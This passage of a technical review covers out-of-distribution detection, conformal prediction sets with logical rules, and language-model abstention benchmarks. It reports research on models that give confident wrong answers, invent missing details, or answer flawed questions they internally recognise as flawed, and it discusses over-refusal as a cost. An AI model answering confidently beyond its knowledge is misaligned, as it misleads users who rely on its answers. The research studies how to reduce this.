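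The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The result in the second row holds because, if every OOD input is more than a distance $\tau$ from every familiar one, the learner can accept anything within $\tau$ of a training example without ever accepting an OOD input. It rejects fewer familiar inputs as the examples fill the familiar region. The k-nearest-neighbour score works on the same principle, and Fang and colleagues note that a detector based on it converges to the best possible error in this case if the space of inputs is closed and bounded.

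Covering the region can take an enormous number of examples. If familiar inputs fill a cube with sides of $10\tau$ in $d$ dimensions, covering it takes at least $5^d$ examples, which is more than $10^{69}$ for $d = 100$. Real images occupy a much smaller part of the space, so this is a worst case. A network's features may also lack the required gap. In Li and colleagues' three-class network, for example, dogs overlapped almost entirely with cats.

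Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Their theory supports detection of far-OOD images. They leave open whether near-OOD images, which may overlap with familiar ones, can be detected. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties of this kind.

### Prediction sets that agree with known rules

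Conformal inference can also return a set of possible answers instead of accepting or rejecting an input. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) describes COCOCO, a method that combines such sets with symbolic knowledge. The method applies to systems in which a network recognises several concepts in an input and a reasoning layer derives a label from them. In one of the paper's examples, the concepts are two handwritten digits and the label is their sum.

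To form a set for one digit, the program gives each candidate from 0 to 9 a score that is higher when the network assigns it a lower probability. The calibration scores are those of the correct digits in labelled images. The set contains every candidate whose conformal p-value is above the chosen error level. If this puts the cut-off at a probability of 0.2, an image with probabilities of 0.6 for 7, 0.3 for 1 and 0.1 for 9 gets the set {1, 7}. At an error level of 10%, at least 90% of such sets contain the correct digit on average. Researchers call this share coverage, a word that also has other meanings. The program forms a set of possible sums in the same way.

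With several concepts, errors add up. If each of two digit sets misses the correct digit 10% of the time, at least one could miss up to 20% of the time. To keep the joint error at or below $\beta$ for $k$ concepts, the program gives each concept an error level of $\beta/k$. The chance that at least one set misses is then at most $k \times \beta/k = \beta$, whether or not the misses are related. Geifman and El-Yaniv divided $\delta$ by 15 for the same reason. Lower error levels require larger sets. With 20 concepts and a joint level of 10%, each set has an error level of 0.5%, and with fewer than 199 calibration examples it would have to contain every candidate.

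The rules then remove combinations that do not fit. Suppose the digit sets are {1, 7} and {5, 6}, and the set of sums is {11, 12, 13}. The four possible pairs add up to 6, 7, 12 and 13. The program removes (1, 5) and (1, 6), because 6 and 7 are not in the set of sums, and removes the sum 11, because no pair adds up to 11. This leaves (7, 5) and (7, 6) with the sums 12 and 13. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that one such pass is always enough. If nothing remains, the digits and the sum contradict each other, which is a reason for a program to abstain.

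Pruning can remove the right answer if either original set missed it. If the rules are correct and complete, the correct concepts and the correct label each remain with probability at least $1 - \alpha - \beta$, where $\alpha$ is the error level for labels. With both levels at 10%, the guarantee is 80%, again assuming exchangeable inputs. If someone writes a K in place of a digit, there is no correct digit for the set to contain, but the program may still find a pair of digits that fits one of the sums.

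The experiments tested two neuro-symbolic systems at error levels of 10%. The table shows results for one of them, DeepProbLog. Size is the average number of concept combinations in a set, and the last two columns give the share of sets that contain the correct combination.

| Data | Size before pruning | Size after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 5.3 | 2.9 | 91% | 83% |
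| Restaurant reviews | 75.1 | 53.5 | 90% | 83% |
| Objects (RIVAL-10) | 6.3 | 5.9 | 92% | 84% |
| Digit sums (MNIST-EvenOdd) | 100 | 12.1 | 100% | 90% |

The smaller sets contain the correct combination 7 to 10 percentage points less often, but they are still far more reliable than the network's single best guess, which was right for 47% of the X-rays and 13% of the digit pairs.

The network's reading of the digits contributed nothing to the digit result, which looks like the largest gain. The network had trained only on sums and had learned to get many of them right while misreading the digits, so its digit sets contained all 100 possible pairs. The roughly 12 pairs that remained were all the pairs that add up to one of the sums in the label set.

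The rules for the object data are incomplete because dogs and horses have the same listed attributes, as do cars and trucks. Even given the right attributes, the rules recover the right class only 80% of the time. This lowers the guarantee for labels from 80% to 62%, although 89% of the label sets actually contained the right class. A wrong rule can also remove the right answer, and incomplete tests for generated code can cause the same problem.

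A variant of COCOCO lets the operator fix the size of the sets instead of the error level. It replaces p-values with e-values, non-negative numbers that average at most 1 for the correct answer, so a large value is evidence against a candidate. Using e-values also avoids dividing the error level among the concepts. On the chest X-rays, Bortolotti and colleagues limited the sets to at most 2 labels and 5 concept combinations. The sets contained the correct label 91% of the time, compared with an average target of 82%, and the correct combination 89% of the time, compared with an average target of 77%.

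## Language models and questions they should not answer

Engineers who build an image classifier have a list of its classes and can count anything else as unfamiliar, but developers of a language model have no such list. They train the model to predict the next word across a large part of the public web, often without publishing which texts they used. Nearly every long question a user types is a new string of words, but most are easy to answer because they combine familiar words and facts. A question asking who was a village's postmaster in 1931 can be hard because the training text may contain thousands of sentences of the same form and still lack the name.

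Unusual prompts do cause some errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, suggest that asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may trip up some models because the question is rare in training data. But their main result concerns prompts from the training distribution itself. It covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and assumes that the training text contains no errors. Let $sr$ be the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. After this first stage of training, the model's error rate is at least

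$$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

with a probability of 99% or more. Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $m$ is the number of wrong answers each question has (364 for a birthday), and $\delta$ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the training data. If 20% of a billion training examples give a birthday that appears nowhere else, and $\delta$ is zero, at least 19% of the model's responses will be false. Later training can still teach the model to decline, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, stresses that such errors are therefore not inevitable.

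Because familiarity is a poor guide, researchers mostly test questions that no model should answer directly, whatever it trained on. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the usual categories describe the question and are the same for every model, so they don't explain why a particular model cannot answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) is closer to a test of unfamiliar inputs, because it asks about concepts that do not exist. It reports that a model's behaviour on these is a reliable proxy for its behaviour on rare real ones.

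### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, assembled 20 data sets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, plus answerable ones for comparison. They sorted them into six scenarios (the examples here are illustrative):

| Scenario | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | How many fish are in the Atlantic right now? |
| False premise | When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize? |
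| Stale | Who won the most recent World Cup? |
| Subjective | Is Rome a better city than Paris? |
| Underspecified context | A maths problem without the numbers it relies on |
| Underspecified intent | When did the king die? |

Three of the data sets are standard maths and science tests from which the researchers deleted everything before the final question in each problem. A story about a baker's loaves might become "How many are left?" *EARS* (2026), a paper on systems of several cooperating models, cautions that artificially altered questions may differ from those users ask.

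Abstention here includes saying "I don't know", asking for more information, adding a caveat and correcting a false premise. Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each response as an abstention or not, and was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. If its error rate is the same for abstentions and other responses, the measured differences between models are smaller than the true ones. For example, true abstention rates of 80% and 40% would be measured as about 73% and 42%.

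The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same average recall, although larger models usually do better on ordinary tests.

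Training mattered more. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each training stage. Training on example dialogues and then on human preferences improved abstention in most scenarios, but not on questions with missing context, possibly because such questions were scarce in the training data. Abstention got worse in the last stage, which rewarded the model whenever a program could confirm that its answer was right.

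They then compared two reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, with the ordinary models on which they were based. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it was lower even in maths and science, the fields that reasoning training targets. When the researchers let one of the models reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed level or declined. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written steps but still gave a definite answer.

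Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding models for right answers biases them towards answering. The Tülu result supports this more directly than the results for the two reasoning models, which learned by imitating worked solutions. A reward could have affected those two only through the model that wrote the solutions.

Both kinds of model became better at abstaining when their system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation, described the situations in which they should not answer. The prompt did not significantly increase unnecessary abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues consider it useful in practice but doubt that it addresses the underlying problem.

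### Unsolvable problems that models answer anyway

Some models express doubts about a flawed question in their written reasoning but answer it anyway, which suggests that they detect the flaw. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used competition maths problems made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key number, and instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

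The models failed in two ways. Some invented the missing detail, such as a $9.99 handling charge, and computed an answer from it. Others reasoned in circles until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens (pieces of words). When the researchers interrupted this reasoning and asked for an immediate answer, the models abstained correctly in more than half of these cases.

Liu and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to separate solvable from unsolvable problems using the numbers inside the network. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning progressed and passed 80% for most models by the end. In a further test, the models could often explain what was wrong with a problem, but this is weaker evidence because the prompt had already told them the problem was unanswerable.

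The researchers then built a monitor that tracks these internal signals and encourages the model to abstain when they indicate that a problem is unsolvable. The table shows the percentage of unsolvable problems on which each model abstained and the percentage of solvable ones it got right.

| Model | Abstained, before | Abstained, after | Right, before | Right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 60.9 | 62.0 | 60.9 |
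| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 73.9 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 | 74.3 | 70.4 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 75.3 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 65.0 |

So the information was present in the model, and using it lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. But the probe had trained on problems with the same kinds of alteration, and a false premise in a history question may be represented differently.

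### Comparing several sampled answers

Semantic entropy needs no access to the inside of the network. The program asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. If $p(C)$ is the share of answers in group $C$, the semantic entropy is

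$$SE = -\sum_C p(C) \log p(C)$$

and the system abstains when it is high. Suppose three answers to a question about the capital of France are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris". They form one group, so the entropy is 0. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (all wrong). These form three groups, so the entropy is $\log 3$, or 1.10, the maximum for three answers. An entropy computed from the exact wording would be 1.10 in both cases.

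Comparing the meanings of several sampled answers to the same question catches confabulations, which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes as answers given without sufficient knowledge, often incompatible from one sample to the next. It misses a false answer that the model repeats every time, which only a check against an outside source would catch. It can also wrongly flag a request such as "name a prime number", which has many correct answers.

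### Familiar names

A model may also have an internal switch between answering and declining. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced one in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They divided the model's activity into features, patterns that each tend to correspond to a recognisable concept. Some features promote a reply such as "I don't know" and are active by default. Others respond to well-known people and things, and suppress the default features. The model said which sport Michael Jordan plays but declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

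A name can be familiar to a model even when the requested fact is missing, and the switch may then turn off the refusal by mistake. This could explain some of the errors that Kalai and colleagues collected, such as the wrong titles that three popular chatbots gave for Adam Kalai's dissertation, though nobody has traced the cause in those models. An outlier score has a similar weakness because it measures whether the input looks familiar, not whether the answer is right.

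*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) looks for a similar mechanism in ten open models from five families. Its tests include questions with no definitive answer, reading passages that lack the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed.

### Training a model to refuse

Developers can also train a model directly to refuse questions. In the simplest method, they ask the model many questions, check its answers, and train it to reply "I don't know" to the questions it got wrong. The resulting training data fits only that model, because another may get different questions wrong.

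Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards, lets developers set how readily the model abstains. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) gives the model a reward $c$, between 0.2 and 0.8, for abstaining and states the level of risk in one sentence of the prompt. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right is above $c$. The prompt can therefore change how readily a single model answers. Abstain-R1, a method that *EARS* describes, uses rewards to train a model both to abstain and to ask a follow-up question about what is missing.

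A reward for efficient reasoning can also reduce the harm to abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues found in reasoning models, according to *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026). This fits the finding that longer reasoning did not improve abstention and sometimes made it worse.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that confident errors persist, although developers have many ways to reduce them, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 5% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing always gives a better average score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers choose models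 and training methods partly by these scores.

Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. With a penalty of $L$ points, a model with a probability $p$ of being right expects $p - L(1-p)$ points from answering. This is positive only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A test designer who wants answers only above 75% confidence therefore needs a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer. At 75%, the expected score is $0.75 - 3 \times 0.25 = 0$, the same as for abstaining, and at 60% it is −0.6. (The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) This is Chow's rule with rejection penalized one quarter as much as an error.

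In the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how a simple safeguard affects a model's score. The model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent, much like semantic entropy with two samples. The test used 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

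| Model | Right, alone | Wrong, alone | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer judged by accuracy would leave it out. Under a penalty of 1 per error, all four models scored higher with the safeguard. When the question included the scoring rule, the safeguard helped at every penalty tested, including zero, where the model had instructions to pick its better answer instead of abstaining.

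This shows that accuracy grading favours guessing, but not that it caused the models' habits, because the researchers trained no model under different rules. The Tülu result is closer to such a test, since the final training stage rewarded only right answers and abstention fell. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also names benchmarks as a cause, but adds that human raters often prefer confident answers and that models learn this preference from their ratings. New benchmark rules would not remove this second possible cause.

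Stating the penalty also does not make a model good at judging its own chances of being right. When the prompt announced penalties of 3 or 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that adjusts well to announced penalties may still guess when the user doesn't mention one.

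### How recent models score

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a widely reported benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, already penalises errors. It contains 6,000 expert-level factual questions, written with the help of an automated system. The prompt instructs the model to answer only if it is confident and states that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that always abstained, and therefore scored zero, would have come fourth.

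Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score then, at 4.8. Artificial Analysis later ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 33, and after that listed GPT-6 Astra at 44. The current edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. Gemini 4 Carbon leads it with 54.

The table shows how much each model knows separately from how well it refrains from answering when it does not know. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. Some of the figures are calculated from published ones.

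| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 31% | 5 | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Original | 57% | 37% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 54 | 11% |

GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5 because it answered more questions correctly, but it was no more likely to decline when it lacked the answer. Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most correct answers, but when it lacks one it usually gives a wrong answer. Gemini 4 Carbon gives fewer correct answers and mostly declines the other questions. Which of the two ranks higher depends on the penalty for errors. With no penalty, Fable would lead by 68 to 59. Carbon moves ahead once the penalty is a little over half a point per error, and at a penalty of 3 it would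 score about 45 and Fable about 2.

A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the original questions, 1%, so it must have declined to answer nearly everything it didn't know.

All these questions have answers, so the benchmark tests whether a model recognises gaps in its knowledge, not whether it recognises a flawed question. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on flawed questions in May 2026. They took 142 factual questions and removed what each one referred to. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

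The models asked for clarification or declined on only 33.7% of the incomplete questions. Among the questions they answered, the error rate was 39.1% for the complete versions and 52.0% for the incomplete ones. Of all wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think". Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. The models ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting and were told to answer accurately and concisely, so they might have asked for clarification more often if the prompt had invited questions.

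The study also shows how much these rates depend on labelling. The two human raters agreed closely but marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. A later AI-assisted audit changed 247 labels to abstentions.

### Declining questions that have an answer

Any of these methods can make a model refuse too often. In the SimpleQA test, the safeguard lowered the share of right answers by 13 percentage points for Grok 4 and by only 3 for Claude Opus 4.5. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an error would do. A wrong answer matters less to a student checking a date than to the owner of a sick dog asking for a dose.

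Kirichenko and colleagues report high precision on their benchmark, AbstentionBench, meaning that most abstentions were justified. But precision falls when unanswerable questions are rarer, just as it falls for image detectors when unfamiliar images are rarer, and unanswerable questions made up 44.7% of the AbstentionBench sample in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. A model that abstains on 60% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones would have a precision of 91% on that sample, but only 39% if one question in 20 were unanswerable.

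In Sadi and colleagues' test, the five models left only 12 of 710 complete questions unanswered, and most of those 12 were multiple-choice questions whose options were missing. It seems these models could abstain much more often before unnecessary refusals became the larger problem. Asking for the missing detail also inconveniences the user less than refusing outright, because the user can supply it and still get an answer.

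## Traffic signs checked against logical rules

LogicOOD checks the answer of an image classifier against written rules. When the classifier labels a photograph "stop sign", two other networks predict the object's colour and shape, and the program rejects the photograph unless they predict red and octagonal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2024) introduced the method. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) gave the rules weights, so that a broken rule counts against an image without always ruling it out.

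### One rule for each sign

Both studies use the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a collection of photographs of signs from 43 classes. Traffic law fixes the colour and shape of every sign, so the class label of a training image also supplies its colour and shape labels, and nobody has to add them by hand. The law supplies the rules too:

$$\text{class}(x) = \text{stop sign} \;\rightarrow\; \text{colour}(x) = \text{red} \,\wedge\, \text{shape}(x) = \text{octagon}$$

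This rule holds automatically unless the classifier labels the image as a stop sign. With 43 classes and 40 combinations of colour and shape, the three networks can produce 1,720 different outputs. The rules allow 43 of them, one for each class.

An image that passes the rules still gets a neural outlier score:

$$S(x) = \begin{cases} \sum_i \lambda_i S_i(x) & \text{if all rules hold} \\ \tau & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

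Here $S_i$ is the MSP score of network $i$, $\lambda_i$ is its weight, and $\tau$ is the rejection threshold. The average of the three MSP scores also works as a detector without any rules, which both papers call the ensemble and use as a baseline.

Kirchheim and colleagues show examples of unfamiliar images that the rules catch and miss. The classifier labelled one image "priority road" with 100% confidence. Priority road signs are yellow squares, but the colour network predicted red, so the program rejected the image. Another image got the same label and confidence, but the other networks predicted yellow and square, so the image passed the colour and shape rules. A third passed as a "keep left" sign because it looked like a blue circle.

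The fourth image was a real sign, partly hidden, which the classifier mistook for "keep right". The other two networks predicted a yellow square instead of a blue circle, and the program rejected the image. The rejection was useful because the classifier was wrong, but it counts as a false alarm in an OOD test.

These rules cannot catch some mistakes. "Keep left" and "keep right" are both blue circles, so a classifier that confuses them breaks no rule. With 43 classes and only 40 combinations of colour and shape, some signs must share a combination.

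### What the rules catch on their own

Without the neural scores, the strict rules have an AUROC of 0.86 on traffic signs. A strict check produces only two scores, so this figure converts directly into rejection rates. With ties counting one half,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{r_{\text{out}} - r_{\text{in}}}{2}$$

where $r_{\text{out}}$ and $r_{\text{in}}$ are the shares of OOD and in-distribution images that break a rule. An AUROC of 0.86 means a difference of about 72 percentage points. Real signs almost never broke a rule, so the rules caught about 72% of the unfamiliar images and missed about 28%.

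If the networks had guessed evenly and independently on unfamiliar images, only 43 in 1,720, or 2.5%, would have passed. Their guesses are evidently correlated. For example, a yellow square object can lead all three networks to the same wrong sign.

The same rules have an FPR95 of 93.76% in the 2025 paper and 100% in the 2024 one. The evaluation code in pytorch-ood, the library that Kirchheim and colleagues used, treats OOD inputs as the positive class (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*), so FPR95 here is the share of in-distribution images that the system rejects when its threshold catches 95% of OOD images. Under the usual definition, these figures would mean that nearly all the unfamiliar images passed, which contradicts the AUROC.

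A strict rule check that catches only 72% of unfamiliar images can reach 95% only by rejecting everything, including every real sign, so its FPR95 is 100%. The 2025 average is slightly lower, probably because the rules caught more than 95% of the unfamiliar images in a few runs. Ten runs on eight sets of unfamiliar images give 80 results, and if five of these were close to zero and the rest were 100%, the average would be about 93.8%. If real signs were treated as the positive class, as is usual, the FPR95 of the rules alone would be about 28%.

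The rules are more useful when combined with the ensemble. In the 2025 tests, adding strict rules reduced the share of real signs the ensemble wrongly flagged from 0.86% to 0.48%, with 95% of unfamiliar images still caught (a measure called FPR95).

The unfamiliar images in these tests came from general collections of scenes, objects, plants and animals, and from random noise. None showed a blue stop sign, the example Kirchheim and Ortmeier use to motivate their method. The results therefore show how often the three networks' outputs contradict one another on pictures unrelated to traffic, which are easier to recognize as unfamiliar than an altered sign.

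### True rules and wrong predictions

Kirchheim and colleagues argue that rejecting inputs that break a true rule can only improve detection, because such inputs are OOD by definition. This holds when the rule is checked against an image's real properties, but the program checks predicted ones, so a grounding error can make an ordinary sign appear to break a true rule.

The risk grows with the number of networks, just as a Sudoku board with more handwritten clues is more likely to contain a misread one. Adding a rule never turns a rejection into an acceptance, so the researchers expect a growing rule base to reduce the system's usability but not its safety.

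This drawback appears in their test on PrimateNet, a set of 16 ImageNet classes of monkeys, apes and lemurs. One network predicts the class and seven others predict the broader groups. The rules come from WordNet, the dictionary database, and include, for example, that every gibbon is a lesser ape and that no ape is a monkey. They allow 16 of the 2,048 possible combinations of predictions.

Adding the rules lowered the ensemble's AUROC from 0.959 to 0.922, because the program rejected many ordinary photographs of primates. The classifier had mislabeled 46.8% of the rejected photographs, compared with 18.6% of all the primate photographs. The AUROC counts all these rejections as errors, including the useful rejections of mislabeled photographs.

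A third test, on 33 kinds of fruit, used only rules about colour, such as that bananas are yellow. Adding these rules raised the ensemble's AUROC from 0.982 to 0.985. ViM, which uses features and logits but no rules, reached 0.999, so using a better neural score helped more than adding rules.

### Giving each rule a weight

Kirchheim and Ortmeier replace the strict check with a Markov logic network, which assigns a probability to every possible combination $z$ of predicted properties:

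$$P(z) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(z)\Big)$$

Here $\varphi_i(z)$ is 1 if rule $i$ holds and 0 if it doesn't, $w_i$ is the rule's weight, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Because $Z$ is the same for every image, the program can leave it out and use a simpler outlier score that ranks images in the same order:

$$D_{\mathcal{M}}(x) = -\sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(x)$$

The stop-sign rule had a weight of about 4.89 in the experiments. Suppose there are two other rules with weights of 2 and 1. An image that satisfies all three has a score of −(4.89 + 2 + 1) = −7.89. If it breaks only the stop-sign rule, the score rises to −3. If it breaks only the other two, the score rises to −4.89, so breaking one rule with a large weight can raise the score more than breaking two with small weights. Breaking the stop-sign rule makes a combination about 133 times less likely, since $e^{4.89}$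 is about 133. An operator can also trace the increase of 4.89 to the rule that caused it, which a neural outlier score does not allow.

The program learns the rules' weights from in-distribution images by choosing the weights that make the observed combinations most probable. A rule that these images rarely break tends to get a large weight.

To include a neural score $D(x)$, the program first converts it into the share of in-distribution images that score at least as high:

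$$q(x) = P\big(D(X) \ge D(x)\big)$$

This resembles a conformal p-value, but it comes from a fitted extreme-value curve instead of a count of calibration scores, so the conformal guarantee does not apply. The final score is the product $D_{\mathcal{M}}(x) \times q(x)$. With the same three weights, it works out as follows:

| | Ordinary neural score ($q = 0.5$) | Unusual neural score ($q = 0.01$) |
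|---|---|---|
| All rules hold | −3.95 | −0.08 |
| Stop-sign rule broken | −1.50 | −0.03 |

A threshold of −2 would accept only the image in the top left cell, so either signal can cause a rejection by itself. Without the conversion to $q$, the AUROC of the combination with the ensemble fell from 0.999 to 0.862, the same as for the rules alone.

The product has a weakness because weights can be negative. If the rule score $D_{\mathcal{M}}$ is above zero, a smaller $q$ lowers the product towards zero, so an image that is unusual for the network gets a lower outlier score than an ordinary one.

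On traffic signs, the weights made almost no difference. False alarms here are the FPR95 with OOD images as the positive class:

| Traffic signs | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 0.8617 | 93.76% |
| Weighted rules | 0.8616 | 93.76% |
| Ensemble | 0.9980 | 0.86% |
| Ensemble + strict rules | 0.9985 | 0.48% |
| Ensemble + weighted rules | 0.9989 | 0.54% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.9923 | 1.85% |
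| Mahalanobis + weighted rules | 0.9971 | 1.20% |

This is because each rule applies to one class and the classifier predicts one class per image, so an image can break at most one rule. Images that break no rule all have the same rule score, whatever the weights are. The weights affect only the order of the images that break a rule.

### Rules for faces, found by search

No law defines which facial features go together, so for CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, Kirchheim and Ortmeier used a program to find the rules. The program used 14 yes-or-no attributes, such as grey hair and heavy make-up, and a separate network predicted each one.

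Testing every possible set of the 702 candidate rules would require $2^{702}$ trials, so the search starts with no rules and adds the candidates one at a time. After each addition, it learns the weights again and measures the AUROC on a validation set of portraits and unfamiliar images. It keeps the candidate if the AUROC rises by more than one percentage point.

Five rules remained at the end: every face is young, anyone wearing heavy make-up has grey hair, anyone wearing lipstick has grey hair, anyone wearing lipstick has no beard, and anyone who is not male has no beard.

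The two rules about grey hair are false, but a false rule can help if its weight is negative. Suppose 40% of the portraits show heavy make-up and none of these people has grey hair. The rule that heavy make-up implies grey hair then fails for 40% of the portraits. Two yes-or-no attributes have four combinations, and the rule excludes one of them, or 25%. Familiar faces would therefore break the rule more often than evenly distributed combinations would. On its own, this rule would get a weight of $\ln(0.5)$, or −0.69, and breaking it would make a face look more familiar. Kirchheim and Ortmeier do not list the learned weights for these rules, but they note that negative weights can occur.

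The weights made a large difference on faces:

| Faces | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 0.511 | 91.6% |
| Weighted rules | 0.841 | 41.6% |
| Ensemble | 0.834 | 43.1% |
| Ensemble + strict rules | 0.545 | 76.6% |
| Ensemble + weighted rules | 0.904 | 24.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.951 | 17.8% |
| Mahalanobis + weighted rules | 0.960 | 14.2% |

Strict rules made the ensemble much worse, while weighted rules improved it. But the comparison is probably unfair to the strict method. If it used the same five rules, as seems likely, it had to reject every older person and nearly everyone with make-up. Nobody would choose those as strict rules, and the search selected them because they worked with weights. The last two rows are a better test, and there weighted rules modestly improved a neural score that was already good. The Mahalanobis score alone beat the ensemble with weighted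 rules.

Unlike hand-written rules, the search also needs examples of unfamiliar images, which Kirchheim and Ortmeier took from the Textures data set. When they repeated the search with other data sets, the rules it found usually improved the Mahalanobis score on the remaining data sets, except when the search used random noise. When the search did not require a minimum gain of one percentage point, it kept 40 rules and overfitted the validation set.

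Learned rules can also discriminate against people who are rare in the training data. For example, if the rule that anyone who is not male has no beard is given a positive weight, it makes a bearded woman look unfamiliar. Kirchheim and Ortmeier acknowledge this problem and point out that an operator can at least see such a rule and change its weight.

### More rules and shared networks

The weighted check barely beat chance with only a few of the 43 traffic-sign rules, but its AUROC rose steadily as the researchers added more. The improvement came directly from covering more labels, since an unfamiliar image labeled "priority road" cannot break a rule about stop signs. Some rules helped much more than others, especially the stop-sign rule. That could happen if the classifier labels many unfamiliar images as stop signs, or if few of those images look like red octagons.

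The quality of the networks also matters. On traffic signs, the AUROC of the weighted rules alone ranged from 0.819 with a ResNet-18 to 0.903 with a Vision Transformer, a newer design.

Both papers use a separate network for each property, although one shared network would be cheaper. Kirchheim and colleagues suspected that a shared network would make related mistakes about class, colour and shape, so that its wrong predictions would agree with one another. Kirchheim and Ortmeier tested this by giving the three classifiers a common network and a separate final layer each:

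| Traffic signs | AUROC, separate networks | AUROC, shared network |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 0.862 | 0.477 |
| Weighted rules | 0.862 | 0.536 |
| Ensemble | 0.998 | 0.991 |
| Ensemble + strict rules | 0.999 | 0.570 |
| Ensemble + weighted rules | 0.999 | 0.989 |

The strict rules scored below chance because real signs broke them slightly more often than unfamiliar images did. The researchers had expected related mistakes to cause a drop, but these explain only part of it. Adding the strict rules to the ensemble lowered its score from 0.991 to 0.570. If the only change had been that more unfamiliar images passed the rules, the rules would have had less effect and the score would have stayed close to 0.991. The two strict results together imply that roughly 60% of real signs broke a rule, so the shared network must also have made many contradictory predictions about familiar signs. The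 experiment shows that sharing a network can be very harmful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of related mistakes.

The weighted rules did much less damage to the ensemble, presumably because rules that the training signs often broke got small weights.

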